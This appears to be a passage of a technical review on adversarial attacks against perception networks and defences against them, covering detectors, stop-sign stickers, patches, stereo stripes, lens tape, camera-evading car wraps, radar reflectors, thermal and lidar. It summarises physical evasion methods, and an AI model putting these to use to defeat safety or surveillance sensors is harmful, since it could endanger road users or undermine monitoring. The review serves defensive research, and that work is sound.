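Some results also suggest that the attacks were not fitted to the current weights. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scored 73.9% under CAA and 73.6% under EBAD, both with ε = 10, slightly more than its 73.5% on clean images. An attack fitted to the current weights should not improve the score. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP under EBAD with ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector becoming familiar with VOC photographs, but the change in weights may also have made the old attack images less effective.

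The training used stored examples, whereas standard adversarial training recomputes them throughout. Computing time is a likely reason. OSFD took 44 seconds per image on the researchers' graphics card, so recomputing the examples for 5,000 photographs would take about 61 hours in each of the 50 passes used for YOLOv3. Recomputing them once for a final test would be feasible.

In Zhang and Wang's white-box tests, their multi-task detector's mAP fell from 48.0% on clean images to 29.1% under the class attack, a much larger drop than from 73.5% to 69.1%. They used a different detector and different attacks, so recomputing the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer should not expect a detector fine-tuned on stored images to lose only four points to an attacker who has its weights.

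### Defence tests on driving perception

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared adversarial training with other defences on two driving tasks. In one, a network from OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, estimated the distance to the car ahead. The researchers altered only the part of each video frame showing that car. The table gives the average error in metres when the car was at most 20 metres away. A positive error means the network estimated a greater distance than it did for the unaltered frame.

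| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training on a mixture | Random resizing, padding or noise | Repair by a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4.51 | −1.06 |
| FGSM | 18.34 | 4.17 | 4.62 | 6.60 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 5.84 | 5.04 | 4.98 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 4.89 | 4.73 | 8.42 |

All three defences greatly reduced the errors caused by attacks, but some failed at longer distances. Between 60 and 80 metres, the defence based on random changes made cars seem more than 20 metres too close under every attack. The adversarially trained network had an error of −43.04 metres under random noise at that range, compared with 0.14 metres before training. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training favoured nearby cars over distant ones. But the same network's errors at that range were below 1.5 metres under the other three attacks, so the large error could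 also come from a few extreme predictions or a mistake.

In the other task, a YOLOv8 model detected stop signs. Training it only on RP₂, an attack designed for physical objects, lowered its mAP under FGSM from 72.7% without any defence to 40.8%. Training on a mixture of four attacks instead raised mAP under FGSM to 88.6% and recall from 61.0% to 95.2%.

The stop-sign test was weak, however. Auto-PGD, normally stronger than FGSM, left the undefended detector with 95.1% mAP, while random noise reduced it to 70.5%. The researchers think Auto-PGD has a limited effect when a task has only one class, but a poorly configured attack would produce the same pattern. They also tested the retrained networks on attack images prepared in advance, so these results have the same limitation as those of Winter and colleagues.

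Unlike adversarial training, the other two defences in the table add processing time to every image. Random changes and similar image processing took about 20 milliseconds, and the diffusion model took one to two seconds, which is too slow for driving.

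## Printed patterns, patches and interference with the optics

The attacks in the detector benchmarks changed pixel values in image files. An attacker who can't access the files has to change the scene, the light or the lens. Most physical attacks make a large change to a small part of the image, so training on small changes to every pixel does not cover them. Developers can instead train on large local changes, and they can sometimes prove that the network's output will stay correct for patches up to a chosen size.

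### What a pattern must survive

Suppose an attacker sticks a printed pattern to the side of a truck. The camera beside the track has a 60-degree field of view, and its software shrinks each picture to 640 pixels across. At 40 metres, one pixel covers about 7 centimetres, so finer details of the pattern blur together. At 10 metres, one pixel covers 1.8 centimetres, and much more of the detail is visible. The truck also turns relative to the camera, and the light changes.

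Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list further obstacles to physical attacks. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and the camera may not register very faint changes. Dirt can cover the lens or the object. Digital attacks usually alter the background as well, but someone attacking a physical road sign can change only the sign.

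Attackers deal with this variation by averaging. Let t stand for one set of viewing conditions and t(x, δ) for the picture that results when the pattern δ is in the scene x. The attacker looks for the pattern that gives

max over δ of E over t [ L(θ, t(x, δ), y) ]

This is expectation over transformation again, with the randomness now coming from the scene and the camera instead of from a defence.

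Suppose the network's score for "truck" leads the next class by 2 points. One pattern lowers that lead by 5 points at 10 metres but has no effect at 20 or 30 metres. Another lowers it by 3 points at all three distances. An attacker who optimised for a single photograph taken at 10 metres would choose the first pattern, which fails at 20 and 30 metres. An attacker who optimised for the average over the three distances would choose the second, because the first lowers the lead by only 1.7 points on average. The second pattern works at all three distances, but a pattern with a good average can still fail under particular conditions.

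### The stop-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues tested this idea on real road signs. To represent different viewing conditions, they combined photographs of signs taken at various distances, angles and light levels with computed crops, brightness changes and distortions, because simulation alone can miss physical effects.

The researchers attacked two convolutional classifiers that they had built. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 American signs and had 91% accuracy on its test set. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and had 95.7% accuracy. The researchers knew the weights of both networks. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified a stop sign as one particular speed limit.

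The stationary test used photographs of the sign taken from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack could succeed only at positions where the network recognised the unaltered sign. The drive-by test used smartphone video filmed from a car that approached the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and the network classified every tenth frame.

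| Change to the stop sign | Network | Success in stationary photographs | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Black and white abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers made for the other network | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

With 15 positions, the difference between 66.7% and 80% is only two photographs. However, the graffiti stickers' five failures all occurred at 10 feet or less, and in four of them the network still read "stop".

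A vehicle or roadside camera might classify several frames and use the most common label. This helps when errors are independent, but here the same sticker caused the same error in most frames, so a majority vote would have returned the attacker's label.

Eykholt and colleagues made the attack easier by cropping each picture by hand to match the images used to compute the pattern. When they cropped more randomly, success fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. If any wrong label counted as a success, the rates were 90% and 100%. They concluded that defenders should not rely on physical noise for protection.

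Their tests covered only classifiers. Another group reported in 2017 that altered road signs could not fool existing object detectors, but later experiments contradicted this. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks, describes altered stop signs that the Faster R-CNN detector consistently mistook for other objects, and a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from YOLOv3.

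### Why small budgets do not cover a patch

An adversarial patch can turn a black pixel white, which far exceeds a budget of 8 brightness steps. The patch's location also matters, because it changes only the inputs it covers. In a linear model, by contrast, an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, wherever those weights are.

Suppose two models each have 100 inputs, a margin of 2, and weights whose absolute values add up to 10. One spreads the weight evenly over all the inputs, and the other puts it all on ten neighbouring inputs. The small attack changes every input by 0.03, and the patch changes ten neighbouring inputs by 0.5.

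| Weights | Margin under the small attack | Margin under the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each of 100 inputs | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 1 on each of ten neighbouring inputs | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

Adversarial training with the small attack does not favor either model, because the attack reduces both models' margins by the same amount. However, only the first model withstands the patch. A similar problem can arise in a convolutional network if a strong response from one part of the image outweighs the responses from the rest.

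In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2020), Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik tested PGD training and randomised smoothing against three attacks: printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition, the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and adversarial patches. Both defences gave very limited protection against all three. The guarantee from randomised smoothing covers only changes that are small in the ℓ₂ norm.

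### Training on rectangles and moving patches

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik therefore changed the attack used in training. The new attack places a rectangle on each training image, can change the pixels inside it by large amounts, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

The search has two stages, because a full attack at every position would take too long. The software first slides a grey rectangle over the image and finds where it raises the loss most. It then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version uses the gradient to select a few promising positions before trying the grey rectangle.

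Networks trained this way were highly robust to the spectacle frames and stickers, although neither has the shape of the training rectangle. This is better than one would expect, since adversarial training usually fails on unfamiliar attacks. A likely reason is that the network learns to combine evidence from several parts of the image, which helps against many local changes whatever their shape. This robustness does not extend to a pattern that covers the whole object, because the network then has no unaffected part to rely on.

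Sukrut Rao, David Stutz and Bernt Schiele optimised a patch's contents and position together in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020). An 8 by 8 patch has 625 possible positions on a 32 by 32 image. Their attack starts at one of them and repeatedly tries moving the patch a short distance, keeping a move if it raises the loss. It continues to adjust the patch's pixels as it searches.

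Training on these patches substantially improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs without reducing clean accuracy, but training on small changes to every pixel usually does reduce it. The likely reason for the difference is that a patch leaves most of the image intact. The network can still use fine texture if it doesn't rely on a single region, whereas an ℓ∞ attack can corrupt texture across the whole image.

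These gains, like other measurements of robust accuracy, could shrink under an attack that finds better positions or uses larger patches. Testing a patch at only a few random positions is especially likely to overstate robustness, because the attacker needs only one position that works.

### Proofs by double masking

*PatchCleanser* (2021), by Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal, removes this uncertainty for one patch of limited size. It covers parts of the image with masks and compares the network's predictions for the masked copies. If a mask hides the patch completely, the attacker can't influence the prediction for that copy, but the defender doesn't know which mask that is.

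The developer first chooses the largest patch to defend against, then builds a set of masks so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it appears. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. The masks start at six positions along each axis, with adjacent positions at most 33 pixels apart.

The network then classifies the image once with each mask:

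1. If all 36 answers agree, the software returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose answer is in the minority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the answers for one such copy match its first answer, the software returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose a patch makes the network call a truck a car. One mask hides the patch, and the network labels that copy "truck" and the other 35 copies "car". The software then adds the second masks to the "truck" copy, where the patch is already hidden. If the network can recognise the truck with any two parts hidden, it labels all these versions "truck", and the software returns "truck" even though 35 of the first 36 answers were wrong.

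Suppose the patch makes the network output "car" for only three copies, so "car" is the minority label. One of the second masks hides the patch, and the network then outputs "truck". Because "car" fails the test, the software returns the majority label, "truck".

If the network classifies the clean image correctly under every combination of two masks, including the same mask twice, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. A wrong answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the masks always hides the patch. A correct minority answer passes because the copy whose first mask hides the patch stays correct under every second mask. With 36 masks, the developer has to check 666 versions of each test image, 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair.

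The proof works for any classifier, and training on partly masked images makes a network more likely to pass the check. An older method, from Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), instead classifies narrow bands of the image separately and counts each result as a vote. If each band is four columns wide, a patch five columns wide can touch only 8 of the 32 bands on a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker can move at most 8 votes from the correct class to another, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe.

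| Method and dataset | Patch size assumed | Clean accuracy | Share of images with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting bands, CIFAR-10 | 5 by 5 pixels, 2.4% of the image | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | Square covering 2% of the image | 83.9% | 62.1% |

Both guarantees hold wherever the patch is in the image, but they cover only one patch. Two stickers far apart could invalidate them even if their total area were small. If a truck six metres long fills the width of a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch represents a square poster about 86 centimetres wide. Guarding against a larger patch requires larger masks, which hide more of the truck and make it harder to recognise.

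Computation is another obstacle for a battery-powered sensor. PatchCleanser runs the network 36 times even when all the answers agree, and up to 36 more times for each copy it has to check. Its guarantee also applies to classification rather than object detection. For object detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (2022), also by Xiang and colleagues, hides everything on one side of a line, repeats this for many lines, and combines the detections from all the resulting images. Some of these images contain part of the object but none of the patch. The guarantee covers attacks that hide objects, which matter most to the camera beside the track, but not attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

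### Stripes that mislead stereo depth

The masks and training methods above protect a network that recognises objects. Some devices also use two cameras to estimate an object's distance, and a simple repeated pattern can make that estimate wrong.

A point on an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images. The software finds the same point in both and measures the shift d in pixels. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, the depth is

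Z = f · B / d

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, an object 6 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If the object has identical stripes 10 pixels apart, the software can match a stripe with its neighbour, get a shift of 10 or 30 pixels, and place the object at 12 or 4 metres. All three matches fit equally well within the stripes, so the software can only determine the distance from other parts of the image.

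The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments led by Sara Rampazzi with two Japanese universities. The team found that simple patterns can mislead several sensors, traditional algorithms and neural networks. In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system placed part of it closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough, and an ordinary fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

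For traditional algorithms, Rampazzi's team developed software that recognises repetition and avoids selecting the wrong depth. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to repeated patterns. They chose these defences instead of relying on training with more examples of misleading patterns, and tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site. The study is due to appear in November at ACM CCS, a peer-reviewed security conference. The university's announcement gives no success rates for the attacks or the defences.

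*DepthVanish* (2025), a preprint, had already found that repeated textures that worked in digital tests performed poorly as printed patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures, which produces stripes, made the patches much more effective. They misled two leading stereo networks and an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera, under real conditions. The RealSense test is more relevant to sensor operators because it includes the manufacturer's own processing.

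### Tape, scratches and flashing light

An attacker can also interfere with the camera instead of the object. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* that researchers have paid less attention to such attacks than to patches and projections in the scene. A sticker on a lens produces a similar artefact in every picture, regardless of the vehicle. He, Zhuang and colleagues examine physical imperfections in the lens itself, which people might not recognise as sabotage.

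A group from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* in August 2026 at USENIX VehicleSec, a peer-reviewed, workshop-style security conference. The attacker puts a particular kind of tape over the window of a camera or a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Laskov notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026) that this requires physical contact, but that both sensors are accessible from outside the car. Netzwoche's *Kameras und Sensoren in autonomen Fahrzeugen bieten Angriffsfläche* (2026) also reports that a special film on a camera can mislead driver-assistance systems.

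Attacks that require physical contact are hard to carry out on a moving car but easier on an unattended camera, which may stand in a remote place for months. Neither a small ℓ∞ budget nor a masked rectangle describes a film over the whole lens. Regularly comparing the camera's view with an old reference picture may protect the system better than retraining the network.

Attackers can use light to interfere with sign recognition from a distance. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Other researchers made patches that reflect a car's headlights at night and look inconspicuous by day. GhostStripe exploits the way many cameras record an image line by line. Lights that flicker too quickly for people to notice can leave coloured or dark stripes across such an image, and these stripes caused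 traffic signs to be misread.

Cameras that merge pictures taken at different exposures to show both dark and bright areas have a related weakness. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight*, summarises a September preprint in which researchers used rapidly pulsing light to make the merged picture too dark, too bright or distorted. They attacked road cameras, dashboard recorders, a phone and autonomous cars. The damage happens before the network receives the image, so even a perfectly robust network could not recover a truck that the merged picture doesn't show.

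### Patterned clothing and a wrapped car

The best-known demonstrations of 2026 came from people who make or sell patterns. Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed a colourful shirt to stop cameras from detecting the wearer as a person. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* reports that he tested it on YOLO, an open-source family of detectors. The article gives no detection rates and no test on an installed surveillance camera, so it supports little beyond the claim that the shirt can fool a YOLO detector.

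For his project noRecognition, cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen makes clothing with computed patterns and had a Toyota Yaris wrapped in one. On 7 August, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, the car passed a camera from Flock Safety, whose cameras record vehicles and number plates for American police forces. According to the project, the camera raised no alert, although the system kept the video (Assodigitale, *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*).

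The project's larger figures come from computer tests that simulated the printing and the camera and gave the attacker full access to the models' weights. The best result was 148 missed detections in 240 cases (61.7%) on a detector extracted from an installed camera, and 90% on YOLOv5. The project reports 31.7 million trials on eleven targets, and no single pattern defeated all eleven. A best result selected from so many trials may not be typical of results with a new pattern or a new scene.

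News reports went further than this evidence. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) relays Swearingen's claim to have defeated eleven open-source algorithms and infers that the patterns also fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. A deployed product can use other weights, other image processing and more than one kind of sensor, so success on an open model doesn't show that the patterns also work on these products. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that the public physical evidence from Def Con consists of one test on one Flock camera, without an independent audit, raw logs or the complete video.

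A later test, filmed by the YouTube channel Donut Media together with noRecognition, was less favourable. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes the results:

| Condition of the Yaris | Response of the Flock camera |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with more than 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the bodywork | Still detected, at some moments apparently without any effect from the pattern |
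| Pattern on the bodywork and windows | Did not trigger |

Covering the windows blocked the driver's view, and the car was conspicuous to onlookers. Carscoops attributes the camera's resistance partly to its use of other signs of a vehicle, such as wheels and heat. The test is useful because it involved a deployed camera and a reported failure, but the maker took part and Donut Media had helped to wrap the car.

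Swearingen also said that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence that a vehicle is present is at least 75%. If so, the wrap had to lower the confidence only from just over 90% to below 75%. The project's computer tests on clothing used a threshold of 25%, which is much harder to get under. Lowering a camera's threshold could therefore make a wrap less effective, but with more false detections.

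Centrum.cz reports that Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret so that camera operators can't retrain their models on them, and that noRecognition sells one-off designs. Retraining on published patterns would have the same limits as training on any other stored adversarial examples. A manufacturer would do better to compute new patterns during training, vary their distance, angle and lighting, and then test printed versions in front of the finished camera.

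## Radar, lidar, thermal and radio data read as images

Many unattended sensors, such as radars, thermal cameras and lidars, don't use visible light. Once software has turned their data into images, PGD works on those images as it does on photographs. But an attacker outside the device can change only the scene or the signal, and many changes to such an image can't be produced that way.

| Sensor | What the picture shows | A change an attacker could make in the world | A change that exists only in the file |
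|---|---|---|---|
| Motion radar | Speeds of moving parts over time | A swinging object, or a false echo from a transmitter | One pixel raised by itself |
| Synthetic-aperture radar | Strength of the echo from each point on the ground | A metal reflector beside a vehicle | A separate small change to every pixel |
| Lidar | Distance in each direction | An object in the beam, or a false laser pulse | A point moved sideways out of its beam |
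| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from each direction | Insulating or heated material | A fine pattern with many grey levels |
| Radio receiver | Signal strength at each frequency over time | An additional transmission | One pixel raised by itself |

### How an echo becomes a picture

A radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes. If an object moves towards the radar at speed v, the frequency of its echo rises by

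f = 2v / λ

where λ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 5 centimetres, an arm moving at 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by 40 hertz. The trunk, arms and legs of a walking person move at different speeds, so the echo contains many shifts, which vary over time.

To turn the echo into a picture, software cuts it into short overlapping windows and uses a Fourier transform to find how strong each frequency is in each window. Each window supplies one column of the picture, called a spectrogram. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, used windows of 64 samples, each starting 16 samples after the one before. The value in column m at frequency k is

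X[m, k] = Σ w[n] · s[16m + n] · e^(−2πikn/128), summed over n from 0 to 63

Here s is the echo, and w tapers each window towards its ends. The values are complex, and the network receives their real and imaginary parts as two channels of a 128 × 128 pixel image.

### A pixel change that no echo can produce

Because the windows overlap, each sample affects several columns of the spectrogram. For example, if an echo consists of the samples 1, 3 and 2, and each window covers two samples, the first window holds 1 and 3 and the second holds 3 and 2. The Fourier transform of two samples gives only their sum (the low frequency) and their difference (the high frequency), so the two windows produce a spectrogram of four pixels.

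An attacker with access to the file raises the first sum from 4 to 4.4 and leaves the other pixels alone. In any window, the second sample is half of the sum minus the difference, so the first window now implies that the shared sample is (4.4 + 2)/2 = 3.2. The second window still implies (5 + 1)/2 = 3. One sample can't have both values, so no echo produces this picture. The closest that a real signal can come, measured by the ℓ₂ norm, is 1.2, 3.1 and 2:

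| Picture | Sum, window 1 | Difference, window 1 | Sum, window 2 | Difference, window 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original echo | 4 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| Edited file | 4.4 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| Closest real echo | 4.3 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 1.1 |

Part of the intended change is gone, and the rest has spread to pixels the attacker didn't want to touch.

The constraint is much tighter in a real spectrogram. With the settings of Czerkawski and colleagues, each new column has 128 values but contains only 16 new samples, so a long recording has about eight times as many pixel values as samples. A random pixel pattern would therefore keep only about an eighth of its energy if it were replaced with the nearest pattern that a signal can produce. *A Novel Micro-Doppler Coherence Loss for Deep Learning Radar Applications* (2024) uses 0.2-second windows that overlap by 0.19 seconds, so each moment of the echo affects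 20 windows. Both studies then remove some columns to fit the network's input, which loosens the constraint. If only every fourth 64-sample window remained, the windows would no longer overlap, but neighbouring frequencies within a column would still depend on one another.

### Why a pixel budget can train against the wrong attacks

Suppose a linear classifier's score contains the term

(sum 1 − difference 1) − (sum 2 + difference 2)

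Both brackets equal twice the shared sample, so the term is zero for every real echo. Ordinary training therefore never adjusts its weight, which stays at its random initial value. With a pixel budget of 0.4, an attacker who edits the file can move the term by 1.6, and PGD will do so if the weight is large. Adversarial training then shrinks the weight, and measured robust accuracy rises. An attacker who can only add echoes cannot move the term, so shrinking its weight has no effect on that attack.

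A pixel budget also excludes some changes that are easy to make. For example, a metal sheet swinging in the wind can add a bright trace to the spectrogram, changing some pixels far more than any small ℓ∞ budget allows.

Developers can avoid both problems by applying the attack to the samples. The Fourier transform has a gradient like any layer of the network, so backpropagation can continue through it to the echo. The inner problem of adversarial training becomes

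max over δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ‖s‖₂ of L(θ, X(s + δ), y)

where δ is the added signal, X( ) is the conversion to a spectrogram and ρ limits the strength of δ relative to the echo. Every picture that results is one that a signal can produce. An attacker's transmitter also can't know exactly when each window begins, so training should average over random delays, much as attacks on cameras average over distances and angles.

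### Adversarial training of activity classifiers

Czerkawski and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on half of a set of 1,752 radar recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking or falling. Their PGD attack took 20 steps and, under the pixel budget, could change each input value by up to 0.1. They also tested the effect of starting a recording up to 20 time steps later, which can happen without an attacker. Each time step lasted about 4 or 8 milliseconds, and they counted the result for the worst shift.

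| Network and training | Unaltered | PGD | Worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 86% | 0% | 76% |
| A, adversarial | 79% | 20% | 58% |
| A, adversarial and time-shifted | 90% | 32% | 81% |
| B, ordinary | 89% | 0% | 77% |
| B, adversarial | 84% | 40% | 78% |
| B, adversarial and time-shifted | 84% | 35% | 74% |

All the networks were trained with random noise as strong as the signal, yet without adversarial training neither network A nor network B classified any attacked recording correctly. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked recordings to 20%, which is hardly better than guessing among six activities. It also lowered network A's accuracy under time shifts, which are certain to occur in use, by 18 percentage points. Adding time-shifted recordings to the training data reversed this loss. Adversarial training had not caused such a loss in the smaller network B,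 but adding the shifted recordings lowered its accuracy under time shifts from 78% to 74%.

The networks did much better when given the same echo as a cadence-velocity diagram, which shows how regularly each speed recurs but not when it occurs. Adversarially trained networks had 87% accuracy on unaltered recordings and 81% and 80% under PGD. Even ordinarily trained networks kept 58% and 27% under PGD. However, the attack again changed pixels, and a change of 0.1 may correspond to a much stronger or weaker signal in one kind of picture than in the other. A fair comparison would add the same false echo to the recording before converting it to each kind of picture.

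### Reflectors in synthetic-aperture radar

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) makes detailed images of the ground from an aircraft or satellite. The radar sends pulses from successive positions along its path, and software combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. SAR works at night and through cloud. Classifiers that identify vehicles in these images mostly use MSTAR, a public dataset with ten types of military vehicle.

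In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three convolutional networks on MSTAR and on five ship classes from FUSAR-Ship. They used 10-step PGD for training and 20-step PGD for testing, both with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | MSTAR, unaltered | MSTAR, PGD | FUSAR-Ship, unaltered | FUSAR-Ship, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
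| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

Wickramasinghe and colleagues compressed a Two-Stream network to 0.18 megabytes by removing the least useful filters and storing the weights as 8-bit numbers. It remained robust, with 82.5% accuracy under PGD. On a configurable chip it used about 7 millijoules per image, compared with 240 for the uncompressed network on a server processor. This is encouraging for battery-powered devices, though the researchers tested only with PGD, not with a suite of attacks such as AutoAttack.

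The MSTAR scores are also easier to achieve than they look. In the standard split, each class contains a single vehicle, which the radar imaged from 17 degrees above the horizon for training and 15 degrees for testing. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that SAR networks may focus more on the monotonous background than on the vehicle. A network that relies on the background can look robust to attacks that alter the vehicle, but fail when the vehicle is parked somewhere else.

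*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) points out that attackers can hardly break into the radar system to change these pixels, but can place objects near the vehicle. The usual choice is a corner reflector, made of metal plates at right angles, which returns a strong echo. In MSTAR images, each reflector appears as a spot several pixels wide with weaker side lobes, because the radar can only separate points about 30 centimetres apart and software computes 128 by 128 pixels from 85 by 85 measurements.

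Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, built an attack from such spots. They replaced the pixel budget with a limit on the number N of reflectors and on the properties of each one:

max over r₁, …, r_N of L(θ, x + I(r₁, …, r_N), y)

Each r lists a reflector's position, strength, type, length and orientation, and I is the picture the reflectors would produce. The attack follows the gradient with respect to these properties, starting from 100 random arrangements at once. On 1,000 pictures that all eight tested networks had classified correctly, one reflector caused an error in 53.7% of cases on average, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%. Attackers without the weights were less successful, with three-reflector arrangements computed on VGG11 fooling the other seven networks in 33% of cases.

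Peng and colleagues then trained a classifier on images containing adversarial reflectors, which raised its accuracy under the reflector attack by more than 40 percentage points on average. Training on conventional pixel attacks barely helped against reflectors. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can target the wrong changes. The PGD scores of Wickramasinghe and colleagues may therefore be weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who puts metal on the ground.

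The reflector attack by Peng and colleagues simplifies the physics by adding the reflectors' brightness to the finished picture, while real echoes are waves that can partly cancel. It also assumes that the radar's position is known. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates each reflector's echo and the processing that follows, and chooses positions that work over a range of viewing angles. Four reflectors fooled one classifier in 69.1% of cases. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack on a real SAR system. They also note that people find SAR pictures hard to read, so an attacker has less need to hide the change, and the usual reason for a small budget hardly applies.

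### Radio signals

A radio receiver can also produce a spectrogram, from which a network can tell what kind of transmitter is active. An attacker's added signal reaches the receiver by several paths and with an unknown delay. The constraints from overlapping windows also apply. Much of the research concerns modulation classifiers, which recognise how a transmitter encodes its data. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), for example, combines adversarial training for such classifiers with adaptation to new radio conditions.

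*Test-time Adversarial Detection and Robustness for Localizing Humans Using Ultra Wide Band* (Kolli, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for locating the key of a keyless car. Six sensors in and around the car record how a short radio pulse arrives, and a small convolutional network decides which of six places the key is in. The dataset had 461 recordings, half of them for training. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings from 93% to between 57% and 72%, depending on the attack used in training.

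The results under attack are difficult to trust. At the largest budget, the undefended network had 7% accuracy under FGSM but 75% under PGD, and a working version of PGD should not be so much weaker than FGSM. Kolli and colleagues proposed a different defence, which detects and clips suspicious inputs. Its accuracy under FGSM fell to 56% and then rose to 90% as the budget grew. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the best attack cannot rise. The rise is more likely due to the attack overshooting than to the network becoming safer.

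### Thermal frames

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which software converts to grey values, so printed colours have no direct effect on the image. An attacker has to change how much heat a surface gives off, for instance with insulation or heating elements. Gupta and Passerone describe a pattern resembling a QR code that deceived infrared pedestrian detectors from a range of angles in both digital and physical tests. For adversarial training, a few coarse warm and cold patches model such attacks better than separate changes to the grey value of every pixel.

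Attackers can also exploit the conversion of temperatures to grey values. Many thermal cameras rescale each frame so that the coldest point becomes black and the hottest white. If a scene ranges from 10 to 30 °C, a truck 5 degrees warmer than the road stands out by 64 of 255 brightness steps. An attacker who places a 110 °C object in a corner of the view reduces that difference to 13 steps without touching the truck, and changes most of the picture by more than 8 steps. A developer can prepare a network for this by adding hot objects to the stored temperature readings before rescaling them. No attack on the finished picture would imitate this effect.

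### Lidar points

A lidar sends laser pulses in many directions and measures how long each takes to return. The result is a point cloud, a list of positions in space. Software can turn the point cloud into a range image, with one row for each laser beam, one column for each horizontal direction, and distance as the pixel value. Software can also sort the points into small boxes called voxels, or project them onto a camera image as a depth map.

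Changing a pixel in a lidar range image moves a point nearer or farther along its beam. An object placed in front of a truck can shorten the measured distance for all the neighbouring beams that hit it, but an ordinary object can't make a beam pass through the truck and measure the distance to the wall behind. Some defences listed in *Hi-ALPS* (2025) check point clouds against such rules about distance and hidden surfaces.

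Most test attacks ignore these limits. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a test framework, applies PGD directly to the range image for networks that label each point. For object detectors, it moves, removes or adds points in the cloud. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes the same three operations and describes them as digital changes to the input that don't require altering the surroundings. Physical attacks also exist. Gupta and Passerone cite an experiment in which detectors mistook 3D-printed polyhedrons for vehicles.

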